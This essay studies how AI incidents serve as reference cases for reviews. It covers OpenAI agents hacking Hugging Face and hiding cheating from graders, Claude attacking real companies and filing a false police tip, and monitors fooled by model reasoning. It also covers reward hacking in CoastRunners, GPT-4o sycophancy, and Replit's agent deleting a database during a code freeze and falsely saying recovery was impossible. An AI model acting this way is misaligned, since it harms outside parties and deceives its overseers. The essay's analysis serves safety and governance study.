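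They thought the condition about tests was arguably met, since ExploitGym measures hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Deception was uncertain, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Catastrophic risk looked hardest to show, because financial losses were limited and nobody was injured.

The reports of 26 August strengthen the case for a duty to report but do not settle it. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A lawyer could still argue that fooling a grader is different from deceiving the developer. On catastrophic risk, a regulator could now quote OpenAI's statement that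 today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

The outage is much further from the legal threshold. On 5 July OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders, so the three laws would probably not have required a report, even though the outage was the last good opportunity to prevent the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that these laws make a company establish deception or increased risk before it has to report, when reports are meant to help people find out about such things. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose failures of safety or security. The outage would probably qualify. A broader duty would produce many more reports, so they suggest that each one should take little work, with a brief notice during an emergency and the details later.

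#### Oversight inside the company

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants oversight to start earlier. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) argues that American policy concentrates on the release of new models, while companies use more capable, unreleased ones internally with little scrutiny. The research model behind most of the attack is a clear example. She also says that no current policy would have required disclosure, a stronger claim than Arnold and Llerena make.

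Toner proposes regularly running the existing pre-release tests on companies' best internal models, perhaps every quarter. Later, governments could place "resident examiners" inside AI companies, as they do in large banks. Regulators would learn from quarterly tests what the models can do, but OpenAI was already measuring this when things went wrong. A resident examiner seems more relevant here, because they might have heard about the 27 June alert if staff had thought it worth mentioning.

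In *The five-day gap*, written for law firms, Cameron says that firms should look at the whole system through which a model can act, and that "the relevant unit of governance is not the model". In the outage, that system would include the package server and its credentials, and perhaps the on-call staff.

In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Lawyers would notice a difference in wording that an engineer looking for causes might miss. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's post of the same day says that they "should have", which is much closer to an admission of fault.

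### Words that change meaning between teams

Some of the vocabulary that these professions share makes them sound closer than they are.

The word "incident" means different things to different groups. When OpenAI writes that on 5 July "a security incident was opened", it means something like a case file with people assigned to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by the policy researchers Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, uses the word for events involving AI agents that "directly or indirectly cause harm". METR (2026) plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its bounds and how much it tried to conceal this, but not by harm. METR would count the behaviour staff saw on 27 June as an incident. Under Ezell and colleagues' definition, it would count only as an indirect cause of what came later, and nobody could have known that at the time. The legal term "critical safety incident"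 is narrower than any of these.

OpenAI used "containment" in two senses in its first disclosure. It wrote that Hugging Face had "already begun containment and forensic reconstruction", meaning that Hugging Face was stopping an intruder from spreading. Later in the disclosure, it promised to strengthen "the containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices" used in developing models, where containment means keeping a model confined. Hugging Face's containment worked and OpenAI's failed, so a report that "containment worked" could be true or false depending on which sense the reader has in mind.

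Teams mean different things by "root cause". The Pragmatic Engineer praises Heroku in its earlier days for setting other projects aside "to fix the root cause", meaning the technical fault behind an outage. OpenAI, in its alignment chapter, looks for "the root cause and future remediation for the model behavior" in training runs. METR goes further and wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove an agent and whether particular training runs reinforced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By these definitions, the outage has at least four root causes: too many requests, a flaw in the package server, rewards for cheating, and the lack of a clear rule about whom to tell. A team that fixes only one of them can still honestly report that it has fixed the root cause.

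Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) used "warning shot" in July to mean that criminals would soon attack faster and on a larger scale. When OpenAI used the phrase in August, it mainly meant that developers could lose control of their own models. Someone who heard only the phrase could not tell whether the warning was about criminals or AI companies.

### Did the shared name produce agreement?

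Teams agree on some lessons, most clearly within the security profession. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the heads of security at its July emergency meeting kept raising the same themes, including the need to have a tested fallback model ready. This evidence is limited because it comes from a press release for the resulting postmortem, and the people who attended presumably already considered the situation an emergency.

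The professions show signs of agreement in the measures they propose. The Cloud Security Alliance wants an emergency shutdown for risky agents, Lee mentions shutdown authority that managers have granted in advance, and OpenAI now lets the staff who receive an alert end an experiment. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. The Cloud Security Alliance's summary of its postmortem advises companies to treat every agent as a "bounded, privileged insider", a security idea that applies equally well to a model that pursues the wrong goal. Teams can adopt all of these measures without settling why the agents behaved as they did, which is the kind of cooperation without consensus that Star and Griesemer found at the Berkeley museum.

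OpenAI's new response plan should also bring alignment, safety and security staff into the same investigations. That would meet Star's later, stricter condition that the groups work together on the shared object. The only public evidence so far is the plan itself, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well it works.

People disagree about an incident's causes even when they use the same name for it and accept the same outline of events. On the day Fortune published Toner's article, Ciaran Martin, who directs SANS's network for cybersecurity leaders, argued on the SANS panel that the model had done what it was told and had not gone rogue. He said the failure lay in testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix. Toner wrote that the world's best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent" such an incident.

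Later evidence partly supports both Toner and Martin. OpenAI's August post quotes one agent reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and others refusing to take part, which is hard to reconcile with a model simply following instructions. The finding that training had rewarded similar behaviour also favours Toner. But OpenAI's tests suggest that the ordinary safeguards in its products would have made an attack far less likely, which supports Martin's view that much of the problem is fixable. However, OpenAI ran those tests itself, and a safeguard that makes an attack rarer does not change what the model was trying to do. On balance, Martin seems right about what failed first but too quick to treat it as the whole problem.

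Security people do not all agree either. Gadi Evron, who led the Cloud Security Alliance's postmortem, wants controls inside the agents themselves "rather than relying on external telemetry or sandboxing" (confining a model to an isolated environment), while OpenAI is putting much of its effort into better sandboxes. OpenAI also called the event "unprecedented", but iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* found a more nuanced picture in the postmortem.

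These disagreements matter most when somebody has to decide whether the work is finished. Martin would presumably want a secure test environment, and Lee a fallback model that responders have tried out. OpenAI's alignment researchers need a model that stops when it is stuck, and Toner wants somebody from outside to keep checking. A company could do any one of these and sincerely say it had learned the lesson of the Hugging Face incident.

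## How do organisations use a reference case in internal reviews?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a retrospective review, searching past records to check whether its own models had done anything similar. This is a clear example of an outside organisation acting on a reference case, because Anthropic published dates and numbers and gave the Hugging Face incident as its reason.

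### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic staff looked for signs that Claude had done the same. They limited the search to the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have got online.

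The search began on Thursday 23 July. Staff found suspicious transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did during a run) and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had identified three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. On Monday they contacted the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and on 30 July they published their findings. The two affected organisations they reached had not noticed anything.

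In all six runs, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told Claude the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

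Some of these records had existed for about three months. Anthropic explained in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to review the remaining transcripts and an idea of what to look for.

### One run in 23,501

Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501, or about 0.004%. Every run was a hacking exercise in which the model had instructions to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards of Anthropic's products, so this is not Claude's general rate of misbehaviour. The figure probably overstates the risk to ordinary users, who rarely create those conditions.

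The July figure may also understate how often the models act harmfully when an exercise goes wrong. Anthropic later simulated an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so this isn't a natural rate either. But it suggests that the July figure depends heavily on how many of the 141,006 runs put the model in a similar position, which nobody has reported.

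The six runs were not independent, because four repeated the same exercise with the same unlucky choice of name. Running that exercise more often might have produced more attacks without any change in Claude. Anthropic also counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody's real systems, so the count excludes failed attempts.

The denominator was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the July search had used AI agents for speed and had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling records for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic does not give the size of the missing set,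 so outsiders cannot correct the rate.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Seven bad runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than July's, even though the number of bad runs had gone up. Most of the added transcripts probably had little chance of containing such an event, and the models themselves had not improved.

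Anthropic found most of its serious incidents in two days by starting with the records most like the reference case. By its account, the July search found three incidents, the overlooked set contained the fourth, and the scan of 481 million transcripts came last. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets this order wrong and says that finding the four incidents required that scan, which "almost no other developer could run". The error matters to companies planning their own reviews, because the searches that found the incidents were much smaller than the headline implies.

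### The tip that the July search missed

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, five days before the review began. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the police department's site for unsolved murders.

The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content, but the police form had no way to show that.

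Anthropic's July search, as designed, could not have found this event. The transcript already existed, but the task was not a cybersecurity test, so it was not among the 141,006 runs searched. Even if it had been included, the search would have missed it because staff were looking for models that had got online from sealed environments, and this model had permission to be online.

Searching more records did not solve the problem. In August Anthropic checked many kinds of recent internal evaluations, but it looked only for sandbox failures in pre-release models, which excluded Haiku 4.5 because it was already on sale. The September scan covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking and may have included this one, but Anthropic reported only that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

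The tip would not have counted by that standard. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which calls such cases "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the break-ins. The police had reason to see it differently, because they have to deal with the victim's family. To find the tip, somebody had to ask whether Claude had done anything wrong on websites it was allowed to visit.

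Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September because the review had started with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk tasks until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. By Novaknown's dates, the company took longer, with 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

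Starting with the tests that most resembled OpenAI's was sensible, but the others had to wait too long. After finding the tip and several other unintended actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic's four rounds of searching differed in what it was looking for as well as in their size:

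| Period in 2026 | Records | Aim of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cybersecurity runs | Internet access from sealed tests | Three incidents, six runs |
| August | Cybersecurity transcripts missed in July | Same as July | One more incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | Internet access, followed by serious harm | The same four incidents |
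| By 9 October | Other evaluations and internal use | Unintended actions more generally | Four kinds of less severe action, including the tip |

### Why the counts rose

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no sandbox escape or real-world harm. Because the institute's researchers had deliberately given the model internet access, a search for models that had got online from sealed environments would have missed this case, as it missed the Philadelphia tip.

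The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, but it gives no date or number of runs, so its account can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

OpenAI's review went on for months. Altman called it "extensive and ongoing" and said it concerned agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation. According to the Associated Press timeline carried by ABC News, the company found that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, but found no evidence of a compromise.

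Outsiders found other cases. On 4 September, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident. The research lab Transluce found a failed attempt to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Transluce also dated the failed attempts against Library and Archives Canada to 28 May and 9 June, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

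A company can read its models' transcripts but may not think to look for a particular kind of behaviour. Outsiders who don't have the transcripts can still find traces that agents left on public websites, though they may not be able to tell whose agents they were. When both groups search, the number of cases found is likely to rise even if the models behave as before.

The dates of many cases in the Associated Press's timeline suggest that they were not part of a spread of misbehaviour after July, although its introduction said that other companies had "jumped on the bandwagon with their own concerning events". Anthropic's fourth break-in to become public was the first to happen, in January, and the Canadian attempts came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, the jump in banks' cash reports after the Bank of Boston case presumably did not mean that customers were carrying more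 cash.

More searching does not fully explain the increase in reported incidents. Novaknown cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and another outlet that dates 19 of them to August, after the retrospective review had begun. Companies were also using more capable agents as the year went on, so some of the increase may be real. Separating the two explanations would require plotting incidents by when they happened and adjusting for how many runs each company made and searched, which the published figures do not allow.

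Raw counts of disclosed incidents make a company that searches thoroughly look less safe than one that doesn't. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it. A company that never searches therefore has little to report.

### How reviewers compare cases

Reviewers have to decide how closely an incident resembles the reference case. Many outsiders stressed the resemblance. Willison's (2026) blog post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which borrows Anthropic's title, began with "It happened again!" The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases together at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control.

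Giving these events the same level helps show policymakers that the events belong together, but it hides differences that affect what needs fixing. Stronger barriers would have helped only OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's agents found a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and the UK institute had opened its connection on purpose.

Comparisons can also introduce errors. Lowenstein Sandler warned clients that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves". This fits the two organisations that Anthropic reached, but Hugging Face did detect the intrusion and only failed to identify whose agents were responsible.

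Anthropic emphasised the differences. Its July post ended by listing four:

- It had found its incidents by searching its own records, and the victims had not detected them.
- Claude had used an open path to the internet, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw.
- The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.
- The newest of the three models had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

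Safety researchers call the danger in such lists "distancing through differencing". Richard Cook and David Woods (2006), in their work of that title, described how people who review an accident elsewhere focus on how it differs from their own situation, and so conclude that it has no lesson for them. Their example was a chemical fire at a factory where staff had known about a similar fire at a plant abroad and dismissed it as irrelevant.

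Two of the differences Anthropic claimed have proved accurate. Claude used an open path, and the company found the July incidents in its own records, though it is hardly reassuring that the victims had noticed nothing.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the claim about operational failure, which it had based on Claude's written reasoning. That reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, but in September Anthropic conceded that, on that evidence, it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing,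 and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

The claim about the newest model also became weaker. When researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

Even so, there is a good case that Anthropic was not distancing itself in Cook and Woods's sense. The danger they describe is that people stop learning, but Anthropic stopped its tests, told the victims and kept investigating until it had overturned part of its own list. The difference in how the models got online was also worth pointing out, because fixing the flaw that OpenAI's agents used would not have helped a test environment that was connected to the internet all along.

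By September Anthropic had built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack to test whether its models behaved differently from OpenAI's agents. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that Anthropic's ordinary models differed from OpenAI's agents in that situation, but it also suggests that flawed training could have made them behave alike. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic designed the simulation itself and made it much easier than the real attack.

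The July list therefore looks more like a hasty diagnosis than an attempt to avoid the lesson. Its least reliable item mattered most for dividing up the work, because operational failures are mainly a security team's responsibility and alignment failures are not. Anthropic says it was working quickly so that it could disclose the incidents promptly. That is a reasonable priority, but a first review could list observed differences, such as the open connection, and wait to explain the model's behaviour until researchers have tested the explanation.

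### Amazon's operations review

At Amazon, the dispute was about whether AI was a common factor in a group of outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a "deep dive" meeting that Amazon held in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face incident, after outages of its website and app. CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

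Amazon told Fortune that the meeting was a "regular weekly operations meeting". It has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. According to Amazon, an engineering team made a "user error" and the company's systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon gave a similar explanation for an outage at its cloud-computing business the previous December, which the Financial Times had linked to changes by Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro.

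The deletion has at least two plausible explanations. Somebody may have corrected the draft because only one outage involved AI, which would make "trend" wrong. Or staff may have removed an embarrassing connection that the meeting ought to have discussed. The public reports do not show which is right, and both could be partly true.

Amazon's explanation is also reasonable in reliability engineering. A reliability team would ask why one mistake could do so much damage, whoever or whatever made it, and would limit the effects of any single change. But the team might still want to know whether AI tools make such mistakes more often, and would need a record of which changes involved those tools to find out.

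The wording of an internal document can affect what later reviewers find. If a company reads about another firm's AI-related outage and searches its own records for similar ones, it will miss any that were recorded only as "user error". Anthropic could recheck and revise its July diagnosis because it had kept the transcripts. It would be less risky for other companies to record AI involvement as a fact, separately from any judgement about whether it caused the outage.

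### Checklists and exercises

After a review, organisations often turn the case into questions or rules that staff can apply without knowing all its details. Lowenstein Sandler added two questions to its checklist after the Hugging Face incident: whether a company knows which external systems its agents can reach, and whether it could detect an agent that escaped its sandbox. After Anthropic's disclosure it added five more, including whether a company could discover an incident without being told by whoever caused it, and whether its contracts require test vendors to report incidents that reach its systems.

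The firm warned against drawing too narrow a lesson from Anthropic's emphasis on operational failure. It argued that, whatever the cause, a company needs to know whether an agent could do real harm when an assumed boundary turns out to be wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time. This advice still applied after Anthropic changed its diagnosis within weeks, because neither question depended on the diagnosis.

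Anthropic wrote its own list for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says they should keep tests offline by default, verify this before every evaluation, and check beforehand that the environment is secure. They should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. During a run, a monitor should alert a human and end the exercise if the model goes beyond its scope.

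One rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence can be false. It was false in Anthropic's incidents, and the models used it as a reason to treat real systems as fake.

The Philadelphia tip shows that a list of forbidden actions can leave gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had such a list, but submitting an ordinary form was not on it. Under Anthropic's new rules for testers, a prompt should state which actions are permitted as well as which are forbidden. That might have prevented the tip, but the rules apply to cybersecurity tests, and the model was doing a different kind of task.

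Exercises let people practise a response before they need it. The Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to rehearse an attack by their own agent, and Google's engineers have long replayed past outages. Neither example comes with a measurement of how much the exercises improve the handling of later incidents. Lowenstein Sandler offers no such evidence for its questions either, and a company that answers them all correctly in a meeting can still respond badly to a real incident.

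The most concrete evidence that reference cases have an effect comes from replaying real incidents through monitoring software. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated the model's written claim that everything was simulated as true. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic found a weakness that a general question such as "Do you monitor your agents?" would not have revealed.

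The same remedy would have failed in the incident involving the internal research model. There, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Without access to the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic also tested a separate safeguard from its coding product, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled a legitimate exercise.

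Anthropic's newest blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. However, Anthropic built the monitors in response to the same incidents, so this is weak evidence of how well they would catch other kinds of behaviour. Anthropic has also added the incidents to its pre-release tests, but it acknowledges that the earlier tests "did not anticipate them" and that other gaps probably remain.

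## Which earlier AI incidents served the same purpose?

Long before the Hugging Face incident, people who worked with AI explained problems by retelling events. One of the oldest stories still in use is about a video-game boat that OpenAI trained in 2016. Two newer ones date from 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, and Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database.

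### The boat that never finished its race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play the racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course.

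The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The case became a reference case for reward hacking. It was a laboratory demonstration and hardly an incident, since the boat harmed nobody and did what it was rewarded for. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, still includes it and labels it "post-deployment", although the agent existed only in a training experiment.

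Researchers soon turned the story into a test. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues released in 2017, includes a "boat race" on a five-by-five grid. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) still uses it. The agent loses one point per step and earns three for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore step on and off one tile forever, gaining a net point every two steps. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures real progress and stays at zero during this loop. The 2026 experiments had to start with agents trained on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the visible one learns the loop on its own.

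By 2025, speakers on reward hacking were almost expected to mention the boat-racing game. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with "this weird boat racing game" and then turns to the difficulty of defining reward hacking. The story has also spread beyond researchers. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) accompanies a textbook on value alignment, and the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, retells the story for general readers. It is much harder to find reliability or security teams using it.

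The boat incident also led to no obvious changes outside research. OpenAI suggested remedies such as imitating human players or learning from human feedback, but it was already exploring them. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

Human feedback had a similar weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

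Reducing the story to a picture of a burning boat leaves out OpenAI's part in it. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in a benchmark for racing games because it assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The layout of the course also mattered. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon.

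Longer retellings keep OpenAI's mistaken assumption but add new errors. Dharna and colleagues and Broadview Press both call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's post shows a web game and does not mention Atari. The Manhattan Institute writes that a player can win without crossing the finish line. OpenAI's point was that a player can score highly without finishing, and the story is worth telling because a high score is not the same as a win.

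Dharna and colleagues also describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemies. Instead of finishing off a weakened enemy, the agents let its shields recover so that they could damage them again. This example arguably illustrates the flaw, a reward that can be collected repeatedly, as well as the burning boat does, but it is far less famous. The boat story is funnier, and people can see that something has gone wrong without knowing the rules of the game.

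### The update that flattered its users

Human feedback also contributed to an incident in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for many users, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

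OpenAI published two postmortems on GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which explained how the company had decided to release the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

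#### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The contrary evidence came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company had to decide whether a vague impression should outweigh good numbers. It went ahead with the launch and later described this as "the wrong call".

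The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. It measured whether people liked the model, and people are likely to enjoy a model that flatters them, at least for a few days. The new reward signal had the same flaw, so the test could not resolve the testers' doubts. Still, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to say how much weight their unease deserved.

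#### New reasons to block a launch

Before the rollback, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B results looked good.

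OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, considered an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. These were real changes, at least on paper, but the commitment does not specify how strong a doubt must be to stop a release, so a later team could have much the same argument. The criteria apply to launches, so they presumably would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

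#### Who took it up

Willison compared OpenAI's second postmortem to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), written for corporate technology buyers, made the same comparison. A reliability engineer would find much of OpenAI's postmortem familiar, including the timeline, the rollback and the gap in testing.

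*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studies how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, cites OpenAI's rollback to show that sycophancy had already reached consumer products. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) cites OpenAI's first postmortem and warns against overcorrecting, because a model that has learned never to give way to a user may also fail to change its answer when the user is right.

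OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is probably the most useful part of the case for other companies that release models. The short version, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on likes and it began flattering users, leaves out that decision and the other changes in the update. OpenAI did not mention the testers' doubts until its second postmortem, so people who read only the first will miss them.

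### The database that came back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days making an app with Replit's AI agent. He was vibe coding, which means describing what a program should do and leaving the code to an AI system. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

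The agent deleted the app's live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling it back to an earlier state was impossible.

That was false. On 18 July, the day he announced the deletion, Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", in a message that LatestLY reproduced. He had nearly given up on the data, although Replit's quick-start guide, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

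Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Until then, apps on Replit had used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit started separating the two automatically, gave the agent access to internal documentation about recovery, and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a different recovery method for each database. SaaStr thought these changes dealt with most of its problems but would not truly enforce a code freeze.

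According to PC Gamer, Masad also promised a postmortem. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) had to reconstruct a step-by-step record of the deletion from public reports. The times in that record are placeholders, and the agent's reasoning is missing.

#### Reliability writers: can somebody undo it?

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly treats recovery as the main lesson. He pairs the Replit case with another from the same month, in which Google's Gemini coding agent lost a user's files after it didn't notice that one of its commands had failed. An agent with a false picture of the system is poorly suited to repair it, so Vanlightly wants the means of repair kept outside the agent. He suggests logging every operation before it happens, keeping old versions of data, and storing backups that the agent can read but not change.

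In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) begin with the Replit incident and two deletions from 2026, and observe that in all three a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data. They then ran 9,468 trials in which small AI models performed tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. In one prompt, which seems close to Lemkin's situation, they tell the agent that a code freeze lasts until Monday and ask only for a count of cancelled orders.

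With default settings, the share of trials that permanently lost protected data ranged from zero in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the only data lost was a spare copy of one table. In a separate experiment without AI models, Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four database systems, and the minimum backups that the makers recommend reversed every loss of protected data. Both results support Vanlightly's emphasis on recovery, although in the trials with AI models, the choice of model made about as much difference as the choice of database.

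The study also found that agents left no usable report after at least a fifth of the damaging trials, usually because they ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4% of the reports they did write overlooked or denied the change. Missing or unusable reports were more common than inaccurate ones, at least with models this small.

#### Security writers: a threat without an attacker

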